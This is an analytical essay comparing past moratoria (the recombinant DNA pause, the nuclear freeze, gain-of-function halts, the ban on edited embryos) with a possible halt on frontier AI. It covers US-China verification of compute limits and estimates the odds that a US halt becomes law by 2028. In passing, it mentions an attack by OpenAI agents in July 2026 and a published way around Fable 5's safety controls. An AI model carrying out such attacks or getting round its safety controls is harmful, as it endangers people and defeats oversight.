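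Because the rider must be renewed every year, opponents also get a regular chance to remove it quietly. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of its bill, and the full committee put it back within weeks. Tie's first company campaigned to revise the rider. Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal limits, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Courts would have to decide whether states can bypass those limits this way.

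Patents are a less obvious obstacle. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that controls important CRISPR patents, forbids its licensees from using its tools for heritable editing. A company abroad might ignore both the patents and the FDA. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and Berry told the Berkeley audience that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three professional bodies think the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

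Such a project would also be cheap. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, estimates that a fertility and genetic testing laboratory might cost only a few million dollars. Training a frontier AI model requires far more money and many specialised chips, so a violation of an AI halt would be easier to notice. But the rewards for breaking an AI halt would be far greater. Few families need embryo editing, so governments have been able to forbid it without upsetting many voters or any large industry.

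### Did the 2018 births strengthen the rule?

The births of the first gene-edited babies, announced in 2018, at first strengthened opposition to heritable editing. Scientists in China and abroad condemned He Jiankui, who had edited the embryos. A court imprisoned him, and China turned a weak guideline into criminal law. Several prominent researchers who had avoided the word "moratorium" began to use it. In 2019, about six months after the births, a House committee restored the American budget rider that blocks clinical trials of edited embryos. Dropping it would have been especially hard to defend at that time. Nobody appears to have announced another edited baby since.

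The case also showed how little the earlier rule could prevent. Chinese officials acted after the announcement, when the twins had already been born. A rule that depends on disapproval works only if people who see a violation report it, and several American scientists who had known or suspected what He was doing had not made it public.

The births have since given opponents of a moratorium an argument. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that some people think the births show the procedure is safe, because the twins were born and no problems have been reported. That is poor evidence, since nobody appears to have published an independent examination of the children and some effects could take decades to appear. He Jiankui has left prison and resumed gene-editing research without government support. Greely says he has been seen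 as both a hero and a villain.

The start-ups of 2025 probably owe more to better tools and private money than to the births of edited children. But the births weakened one argument against the start-ups, that nobody could edit embryos and bring them to term without an obvious disaster. An AI halt could face the same problem. If a company secretly trained a forbidden model and nothing terrible happened, officials could punish the company, but its lawyers would cite the harmless model as proof that the halt was unnecessary.

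## The nuclear freeze, the recombinant DNA pause and what made moratoria last

In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some experiments on recombinant DNA, and they kept to the agreement without a law to enforce it. In 1982 about seven in ten Americans wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals, but neither country did. A small number of laboratories do the work on frontier AI, as was true of recombinant DNA, and two rival powers lead the field, as was true of nuclear weapons.

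### Seven months without certain experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from two sources. By 1974 some biologists feared that genes for cancer or drug resistance could cross into new species and escape from the laboratory, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). That April the biochemist Paul Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they wrote an open letter asking the whole field to pause.

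The letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It covered only the experiments its signers considered most dangerous, which involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The pause was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

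The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. Attendance was 150 scientists according to the National Library of Medicine and 134 according to Time. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia explains that their discussions led to guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976. The seven-month pause thus produced rules that NIH proposed replacing only in 2026.

The scientists who called for the recombinant DNA pause were leaders in the field and were giving up their own experiments. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government for tools and did not offer to stop working. Timing also helped Berg's group, because no large industry yet depended on gene cloning, although entrepreneurs were already interested in it. ChatGPT had been on the market for four months by the time of the 2023 pause letter.

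### A popular freeze that never happened

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Wittner, reports that Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that if they asked both countries to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". In April 1980, Forsberg and three of the groups published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. Each side would keep its existing arsenal until they negotiated reductions.

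The campaign won most of its local votes and lost the national ones that mattered.

| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Towns in western Massachusetts | Passed in 59 of 62 |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | Passed in 159 of 180 |
| 5 August 1982 | US House of Representatives | Rejected, 204 to 202 |
| September and November 1982 | Ten states | Passed in nine |
| 4 May 1983 | US House, on a heavily amended text | Passed, 278 to 149 |
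| 31 October 1983 | US Senate | Set aside, 58 to 40 |

In 1982, state referendums and dozens of local ones put the nuclear freeze to about a third of the American electorate. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* reports that it won on 25 of 28 ballots that November. Wittner counts far more local votes, but in both counts the freeze won about nine times in ten. In June 1982, nearly a million people marched for it in New York.

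Polls were just as favourable. An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 found 74% for a freeze that both sides could verify and 18% against. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72% for and 20% against. But a New York Times/CBS poll in June 1982 found that support fell from 72% to 30% if the freeze would give the Soviet Union an advantage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982).

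President Reagan objected that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" that a freeze would lock in. Supporters replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall. The White House set up a group from several agencies, including the CIA and the Defense Department, to campaign against the freeze. Reagan also said that "foreign agents" had helped start the movement, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

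Politicians who didn't want a freeze could still vote for a resolution that sounded like one. A rival resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner called for a freeze after the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their forces to equal levels. It had 61 Senate sponsors, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. The resolution that passed the House in 1983 had no legal force. It put the freeze before the cuts, but opponents had added so many amendments that they and the supporters both claimed victory.

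In December 1983 the campaign began asking Congress to cut off money for weapons tests and new missiles, provided the Soviets stopped too. It lost support as a result, because members of Congress who had been able to vote for both a freeze and the MX, a new long-range missile, now had to choose. The 1984 Democratic platform promised temporary moratoria on several kinds of testing and deployment, leading to a full freeze, but Reagan won the election easily.

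The freeze reached stage 5 on the acceptance scale with that platform. Read literally, the scale would put it at stage 6 because of the House vote, but that vote only advised the president, and Reagan rejected the advice the next day.

### Did the freeze campaign fail?

Wittner thinks the freeze campaign succeeded indirectly. On 17 April 1982, about five weeks after members of both parties introduced the freeze in Congress, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the fall of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, met Western campaigners and said his thinking had absorbed their demands, and large reductions in nuclear weapons followed.

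White House records support part of this account. The historian Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes a 1982 memo in which an aide argued for adopting "freeze language" to win over the movement's supporters. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes a conservative activist who complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration", which Wittner considers an exaggeration.

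Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, argues that Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because it had lost much of its strength before the 1984 election and failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term, when the reductions began. Reagan had also favoured abolishing atomic weapons in 1945, when he was an actor, and believed that building more weapons would bring the Soviets to negotiate. Maar takes a middle position, calling the campaign a victim of its own success. Politicians used its popularity while weakening its proposal, and Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile defence system stopped its momentum.

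The freeze campaign probably changed what Reagan said and made him more eager to be seen negotiating. It is much harder to credit it with the treaties, which also needed Gorbachev. The United States never adopted the freeze and went on to deploy the MX missile, the B-1 bomber and the Trident II missile, all of which a freeze would have stopped. Even the later reductions served a different aim from Forsberg's. She wanted to preserve parity, whereas *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the talks laid the basis for arms control that supported American military primacy. A campaign to ban superintelligence could similarly lead to testing rules and a US-China dialogue while companies kept building stronger models.

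### Comparing the cases

The table adds the halts on gain-of-function research and the prohibition on starting pregnancies with edited embryos.

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear freeze | Gain-of-function research | Heritable genome editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | A small research community | Two superpowers | A few specialised laboratories | Clinics and a few start-ups | A few companies, mostly in the US and China |
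| Who controls the money | Mostly public funders | Governments | The US government, for the work it halted | Private investors | Private investors and customers |
| Commercial stakes | Small but growing | Defence contracts | Small | Small | Very large |
| Rivalry between states | Little | Intense | Little | Little | Intense |
| Checking compliance | Informal, among colleagues | Easier for missiles in place than for factories | Easy for federal grants, hard elsewhere | Hard before a birth | Feasible for large sites, hard for small ones |
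| Focusing event | None that did harm | None, but fear of Reagan's buildup | Laboratory accidents in 2014 | Births announced in 2018 | OpenAI agents' attack in July 2026 |
| Organised opposition | Individual scientists | The White House | A rival group of scientists | A few start-ups | Companies, industry super PACs and the White House |
| Substitute for the activity | Less risky experiments | Existing weapons | Safer methods, for some questions | Embryo testing, for most couples | Existing models |
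| Result | Seven-month pause, then guidelines | No freeze | Halts from 2014 to 2017 and since 2025 | Prohibition in force | No halt |

The nuclear freeze had by far the most visible public support of the four past cases, but it was the only one in which nobody stopped the work. The other three had little or no popular movement behind them. In each, relatively few people wanted to do the forbidden work, and either the researchers or an authority that already funded or regulated them could stop it. Halting something as valuable as AI may still require public support, but the freeze shows that public support isn't enough.

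How long a halt lasted depended a lot on what would end it. Berg's group set its pause to last until a conference, which it then held, so the pause was short. The 2014 gain-of-function pause could not end until the government had a policy in place, which took 38 months. The American rule against gene-edited babies continues as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

A halt is easier to keep when people can use a good substitute, such as embryo testing, instead of the halted activity. A ban on superintelligence would leave people with existing AI, which may satisfy most users but not investors who have paid for something better. However, a halt is easier to reject when politicians can support an alternative to it. Jackson and Warner's resolution let senators refuse the freeze without opposing arms control, and mandatory safety standards could do the same for politicians who don't want to halt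 AI.

Focusing events seem to matter less than their fame suggests. Accidents led to the gain-of-function pause of 2014, but the recombinant DNA pause began before anyone had been hurt, and most of the rules against gene-edited babies predate the birth of the first ones.

### The argument from rivalry with China

Only the nuclear freeze involved the kind of rivalry that opponents of an AI halt describe. Their argument that a halt is impossible has five premises:

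1. If the United States stops alone, China will overtake it.
2. No American government will accept that.
3. China will not agree to stop as well.
4. If China did agree, neither country could check that the other had stopped.
5. A country that caught the other cheating would find out too late to respond.

Premises 1 and 2 together rule out a lasting halt by the United States alone. Any one of the other three would rule out a joint halt.

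Whether premise 1 holds depends on how long the halt lasts. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a rival that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to copy, so catching up takes 12 months. Gan's inputs are illustrative, not measured. On either account, the United States could pause for about six months without losing its lead, but it would lose that lead under a permanent ban.

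The freeze polls are good evidence for premise 2, since more than half of the freeze's supporters would have abandoned it to avoid a Soviet advantage. States do sometimes stop alone, as the Soviet Union did when Gorbachev halted its nuclear tests without waiting for the United States. But the Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. An American president might similarly risk a short pause, but would probably come under pressure to end it if China did not follow.

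The Soviet Union was sometimes more willing than the United States to accept a nuclear freeze. In 1964 the Americans proposed a partial freeze, and the Soviets refused because it would have kept them behind. In 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called for a freeze, and Reagan refused for the same reason. Both times, the government that said it was behind rejected the freeze. If that pattern holds for AI, China has more reason to refuse a halt than the United States does. But a halt would also stop the Americans from pulling further ahead, which might appeal to a Chinese government that expected to lose the race.

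Fear of the rival can also make premise 3 true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes lawmakers in both countries backing away from ambitious AI rules to avoid falling behind the other. It also notes that the Cuban Missile Crisis led enemies to cooperate fairly quickly. The premise describes the two governments' present positions well, but it is a weak guide to what either would do after a serious scare.

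### Could the two countries check on each other?

Premise 4 is wrong about the largest training runs, at least if governments prepare in time. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the necessary machines, one Taiwanese company produces almost all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make the memory they use. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to monitored data centres.

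Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size by the number of H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, that would match its computing power. A site equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building its size. One program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample, but none of the four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner is hiding the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection.

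Small hidden sites are a serious problem for strict agreements. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid any unmonitored group of more than 16 H100 chips, about one six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably find. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations. If each chip performed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would pass that limit in a month, but would need nearly ten months to pass the Sanders-Casar bill's threshold of 10^25. A higher threshold is therefore easier to police, but it leaves more dangerous systems legal.

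The draft would use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections as well as satellites. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start those fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These need substantial research before a government could trust them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that progress in distributed training could let a cheater combine many small sites into one large run.

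Research is harder to police than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Better methods would let people build stronger models with fewer chips, so an agreement that restricted only chips would have to keep lowering its limits until inspectors could no longer find violators.

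Scher lists 28 possible ways to enforce restrictions on research, including resident auditors and sting operations. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and Scher guesses that making the work illegal would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. But AI systems may soon do much of this research, and they are easier to copy and hide than people.

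Past arms control gives mixed evidence about inspections. Critics of the nuclear freeze argued that adequate checks might be too intrusive for the Soviets, and perhaps for the Americans. In 1987 the two countries nevertheless signed a treaty with on-site inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection anywhere in another member state at short notice, but none has ever done so.

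### How long a joint halt could hold

Gan's model tests premise 5. In it, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so that computing power doubles every six months. The later one of them starts a secret project, the more chips it has and the faster it reaches the frozen frontier. The other country therefore has less time to respond and needs more expensive monitoring to deter cheating. The agreement can hold only while each country gains at least as much from cooperating as the necessary monitoring costs it.

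In Gan's main example, the weaker country initially needs 12 months to catch up. The agreement stops being worthwhile when that time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the halt. If both countries also do safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost means the agreement never works. A rival with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months and need about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

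These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about what each country values, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is more convincing, and it suggests that a joint halt should also limit the growth of computing power. A data center moratorium in both countries could give inspectors more time, though few of its current supporters want it for that reason.

Rivalry with China is therefore a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a joint halt of a year or two. A joint halt seems technically possible at a high threshold if the two governments start building inspection systems soon. The biggest obstacle is getting China to consent, which work on chips cannot solve.

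### What the famous cases leave out

Five cases are far too few to show which factors matter, especially as several of them occur together. Even a perfect record of halts in small academic fields would be weak evidence about frontier AI, which has high commercial stakes and intense rivalry. These cases are also famous, partly because something unusual happened in them. Few people remember the 1970 US Senate resolution asking the president to propose an immediate halt to new strategic weapons, and calls that never reached a vote are even easier to forget.

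Wider collections of cases add a little evidence. A survey on the legal site Verfassungsblog found many possible cases of technological restraint, some with delays of decades or even centuries. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many more, from airships to fracking, but its researchers have investigated only three: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming) and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. *Efficacy of AI Activism* examined six cases and found that protests had helped to restrain several technologies, though each case received only two to five hours of research.

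The three cases AI Impacts investigated suggest that people can hold back very valuable technologies. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year, yet a taboo among climate scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. That taboo may depend on a few people, because after the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. In the United States, safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. That would be a slowdown rather than a halt, and it happened without a national ban.

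AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives a good reason to doubt that these cases apply to AI. Society would have gained from geoengineering or faster vaccine trials, but it isn't clear that any company could have kept much of the money. AI companies expect to keep a great deal of the money their technology makes. The essay also points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that stops most plants achieves most of its purpose, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

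These collections can't show how often calls for restraint succeed, because they were built by looking for technologies that people did restrain. A fair estimate would need a list of all serious calls for a halt, including those that were ignored, and nobody appears to have made such a list.

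## Estimating the chance that a halt becomes law

A pause on frontier AI or a ban on superintelligence has roughly a 1% chance of becoming US law by the end of 2028, though estimates from 0.1% to 5% are reasonable. A law letting officials block a dangerous model is perhaps ten times as likely. These figures rest on guesses about each step a bill has to pass, so they are most useful for showing which steps matter and what news should change the estimate.

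### How often bills become law

Members of Congress introduced 11,815 bills in 2025, and 274 of them (2.3%) succeeded that year, according to Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Many of the 274 were ceremonial, so the rate for bills that would change how an industry works was lower. Over 26 Congresses, 5.8% of proposals passed, and under Joe Biden 3% did, according to GovTrack figures cited in a reader's letter in The Washington Times. The rate hardly changed when one party held the White House and both chambers.

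Most bills fail early. The House passed 11% of the bills introduced there in 2013 and 2014, and 14% in the next two years, according to Brookings (2017). Bills with sponsors from both parties usually fail too. By the end of April 2018, nearly 4% of bills with a Republican and a Democratic cosponsor had passed Congress, which Quorum's *115th Congress On Pace to Enact Most Bills Since 2008* (2018) called the best rate at that point in a Congress for ten years. Bills from one party, which include both of Bernie Sanders's proposed halts, do worse, and a fair guess is that 1 or 2% of them pass.

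Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists dozens of AI bills, but by 3 August 2026 only one had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* notes that the act does not directly regulate AI systems or their development. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a House version of the data center moratorium, but the proposal had advanced no further.

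Alex Sobel's British bill is even less likely to become law. Its chance is probably well below 1%, because the government has already rejected a ban. MPs often propose private members' bills without government backing just to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The chance would rise quickly if ministers changed their minds, since a British government with a majority can pass most of what it wants.

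### Four steps for a halt, and for a power to block models

The worked example covers a federal statute, enacted by 31 December 2028, that either pauses frontier training across the industry or bans superintelligence. Data center moratoria, executive orders and limits on single models don't count. The bills of 2026 expire in early January, so the next Congress would have to pass the law, with Democrats controlling both chambers and Donald Trump as president. The winners of the November 2028 elections will take office after the deadline. In September, Pinsent Masons thought the Sanders-Casar ban unlikely to advance because the administration and the Republican majority in Congress both favoured AI development. The administration will still be in office after that majority ends in January.

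A committee has to send the bill to the floor, the House and the Senate each have to pass it, and then the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. The percentages below are illustrative, and each is the chance of a step if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Halt, low | Halt, high | Power to block, low | Power to block, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee sends a bill to the floor | 10% | 35% | 50% | 90% |
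| The House passes it | 30% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| The Senate passes it | 5% | 25% | 25% | 60% |
| The president signs, or Congress overrides a veto | 20% | 40% | 30% | 65% |
| **All four** | **0.03%** | **2.1%** | **2.3%** | **32%** |

The low estimate of the chance that a halt becomes law is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. The high estimate is 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.021, or about 1 in 48. As a rough check, the first two steps together give 3% to 21%, a range that includes the House's usual rate of 11 to 14%.

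The last step is getting the bill past the White House. If *s* is the chance that Trump signs and *v* is the chance that Congress overrides a veto, the chance of success is *s* + (1 − *s*)*v*. The high case for a halt uses *s* = 0.35 and *v* = 0.08, which gives 0.40. An override adds only about five percentage points, so supporters of a halt would do better to persuade Trump than to seek a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

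Doubling any input doubles the result, so the input with the widest proportional range matters most. Moving the Senate step alone from its low value to its high one multiplies the chance of a halt by 5, compared with 3.5 for the committee step and 2 for each of the others. The Senate step is so uncertain because Democrats cannot end a filibuster without some Republican votes. Budget reconciliation bills are exempt from the filibuster, but the Byrd Rule limits "extraneous" provisions in them, as Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) explains. A tax on computing power might qualify for reconciliation, but a ban on training almost certainly would not.

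A law letting the government block a model is more likely than a halt to get through each step. Republicans have already sponsored such a bill, Dario Amodei accepts the idea, and the administration has improvised its own version. With these inputs, such a law is 15 to 75 times as likely as a halt. The Senate is still the most important step, but the president matters almost as much, because Trump might refuse to sign a law that limited how his officials use powers they already exercise.

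### Why base rates may mislead

The number of bills passed understates how much law Congress makes. Tauberer (2025), in *Congress’s productive 2025 (And don’t let anyone tell you otherwise)*, counts 1,976 pages of new law that year, 330 of them in a single budget bill. A proposal can become law as part of such a package without passing as a separate bill, as the American rule against edited embryos did. Sponsors might well attach a blocking power to a large bill that Congress has to pass. A halt would be much harder to pass this way. Republicans tried to include a proposed ban on state AI laws in a large bill in 2025, and 99 senators voted to remove it.

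The four-step estimate also describes ordinary politics. A disaster would raise all the inputs at once, because the same event would frighten committee chairs, senators and the president. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One way to allow for this is to estimate the two situations separately:

P(law) = *d* × P(law after a disaster) + (1 − *d*) × P(law in ordinary politics)

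Here *d* is the chance of a major AI disaster early enough for Congress to respond by the end of 2028. In the low case, *d* is assumed to be 2%, and the chance that Congress would enact a halt after such a disaster is 5%. In the high case, the figures are 15% and 20%. The total chance of a halt, with or without a disaster, is then 0.13% in the low case and 4.8% in the high case. The geometric mean is about 0.8%, or roughly 1%. In both cases, more than half of the total comes from halts that follow a disaster. Two people who agree about Congress could therefore give very different odds of a halt if they disagree about how dangerous AI will be over the next two years.

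The executive branch can move much faster than Congress. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came within two days of someone publishing a way around Fable 5's safety controls. A president could in theory send similar orders to every frontier company in the same week. The worked example omits this route, but after a disaster an order would probably come before any law.

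Rapid progress in AI leaves few chances to legislate, since the next Congress has only two annual sessions. If Amodei was right in September to fear a dangerous swarm of AI agents within 6 to 12 months, a ban enacted late in 2028 might come too late to prevent what its sponsors feared. Fast progress could also alarm legislators into acting sooner, so it isn't obvious whether it makes a halt more or less likely to become law.

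### What forecasters expect

Metaculus, Polymarket and Manifold appear to have no questions on whether Congress will pause frontier AI or ban superintelligence by 2028. The closest questions are about broader laws, international agreements or companies.

On Polymarket, people bet real money on whether a US "AI safety bill" will become law before 2027. According to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, a law counts if it forbids the creation or release of specific AI systems, limits how companies train AI, bars AI from certain uses, or requires human oversight. A law keeping chatbots out of one kind of customer service might therefore count. The price was 27% in late April, but the market held so little money that small bets could move it. By early June it had fallen to 9%, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*.

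Many more forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which is easier to satisfy because an executive order is enough. In September 2025, forecasters on the same site gave a 35% chance that a law, regulation or order would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. That question was listed beside Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). The 35% figure is slightly above the high case for a blocking power, which makes sense because the rule is milder and could pass in more ways.

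Two Metaculus questions, listed beside *US restricts compute before 2026?* and *Date of Artificial General Intelligence*, cover agreements with China. The 9% chance of an agreement by the end of 2028 is compatible with the 1% chance of an American statute, because a president can make some agreements without Congress and an agreement could be vague. Even Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to stop superintelligence, wrote that the political will for it does not yet exist.

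| Question | Source and date | Forecasters | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?" | Polymarket, from ClearMarket, June 2026 | Not given; about $99,000 traded | 9% |
| Does the US adopt an AI safety law or executive order in 2026? | Metaculus, July 2026 | 820 | 21% |
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | Metaculus, June 2026 | 144 | 9% |
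| "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030?" | Metaculus, June 2026 | 110 | 5% |
| "US Compute Capacity Restrictions before 2050?" | Metaculus, June 2026 | 106 | 40% |

All of these odds predate the Sanders-Casar bill, the summits with China and the midterms.

Small crowds are much less reliable. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed two nearly identical questions about a US-China treaty to control or monitor AI development by 2030. One stood at 16% with 22 forecasters and the other at 26% with 26 forecasters. The question closest to a worldwide halt is on Manifold, which uses play money. *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* gave a 23% chance of one by the end of 2033, but only nine people had traded. A moratorium on training or deploying frontier AI counts if it has serious enforcement and either the United States, China, the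 EU and Britain all adopt it or a smaller coalition commits to imposing it on everyone else. Manifold's *Will a country ban advanced AI systems before 2027?* stood at 20% in May 2026, with only five traders. One commenter assumed that a ban by a tiny island country would count.

Forecasters now think a company is more likely to pause voluntarily. In June 2025, 85 Metaculus forecasters gave a 2.5% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause of all training runs above a certain size before 2026 (*Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing*, 2024). On 10 October 2026, Polymarket's odds of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of that month were 40% (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next training run.

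That delay might settle a bet on Kalshi, another real-money market. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* explains that the bet resolves "yes" if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 2027. In June the price was 13%. The rule is open to interpretation on whether postponing a run counts as pausing it, and a "yes" would be almost no evidence about whether Congress will make a halt law.

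Bets against new AI laws have won so far. A 2023 Manifold question on whether the US government would commit to legal limits on large training runs before January 2025 resolved "no". Polymarket's question about an AI safety bill in 2025 also resolved "no", according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. But both questions had short deadlines, which passed before the incidents of 2026.

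### Events that should change the estimate

The multipliers below apply to the 1% estimate for a halt by the end of 2028. Those for the committee and House votes follow from the worked example, and the rest are rough judgments. Once a step has happened, its probability becomes 100%. A committee vote has a 10% to 35% chance in the worked example, so if it happens, the ordinary estimate is multiplied by between about 2.9 (1 ÷ 0.35) and 10 (1 ÷ 0.10).

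| Event | Multiply the chance of a halt by |
|---|---|
| An AI disaster kills many people, and nobody seriously disputes the cause | 10 |
| Trump backs a pause, or the US and China agree in writing to stop above some threshold | 10 |
| A committee sends a halt bill to the floor | 3 to 10 |
| The House then passes it | A further 2 to 3 |
| Senate Democrats abolish the filibuster | 2 to 3 |
| Several Republican senators co-sponsor a halt | 2 |
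| Congress gives officials a power to block models | 0.5 |
| A Chinese company takes the lead in frontier AI | 0.5 |
| No committee has held a hearing on a halt by the end of 2027 | 0.3 |

Many of these events would happen together, so applying all their multipliers would exaggerate the change. If a disaster led to a committee vote, for example, the disaster's multiplier would already include much of the vote's. The same disaster would raise the odds of a blocking power less, perhaps threefold, because those odds start much higher.

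A presidential candidate who campaigned for a pause would matter mostly after the deadline, since the winner takes office on 20 January 2029. Manifold's market *Will an American presidential candidate in 2028 run on a platform* covers such a candidate, but its rules also count one who wants a "Manhattan Project for AI", which is close to the opposite of a halt.

The first useful evidence should come early in 2027, when Sanders and Greg Casar must reintroduce their bill. A Republican co-sponsor would suggest that a halt has become more likely. If they replace the bill with Casar's "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, some restriction on AI research becomes more likely, but the general pause and the ban on superintelligence become less likely.
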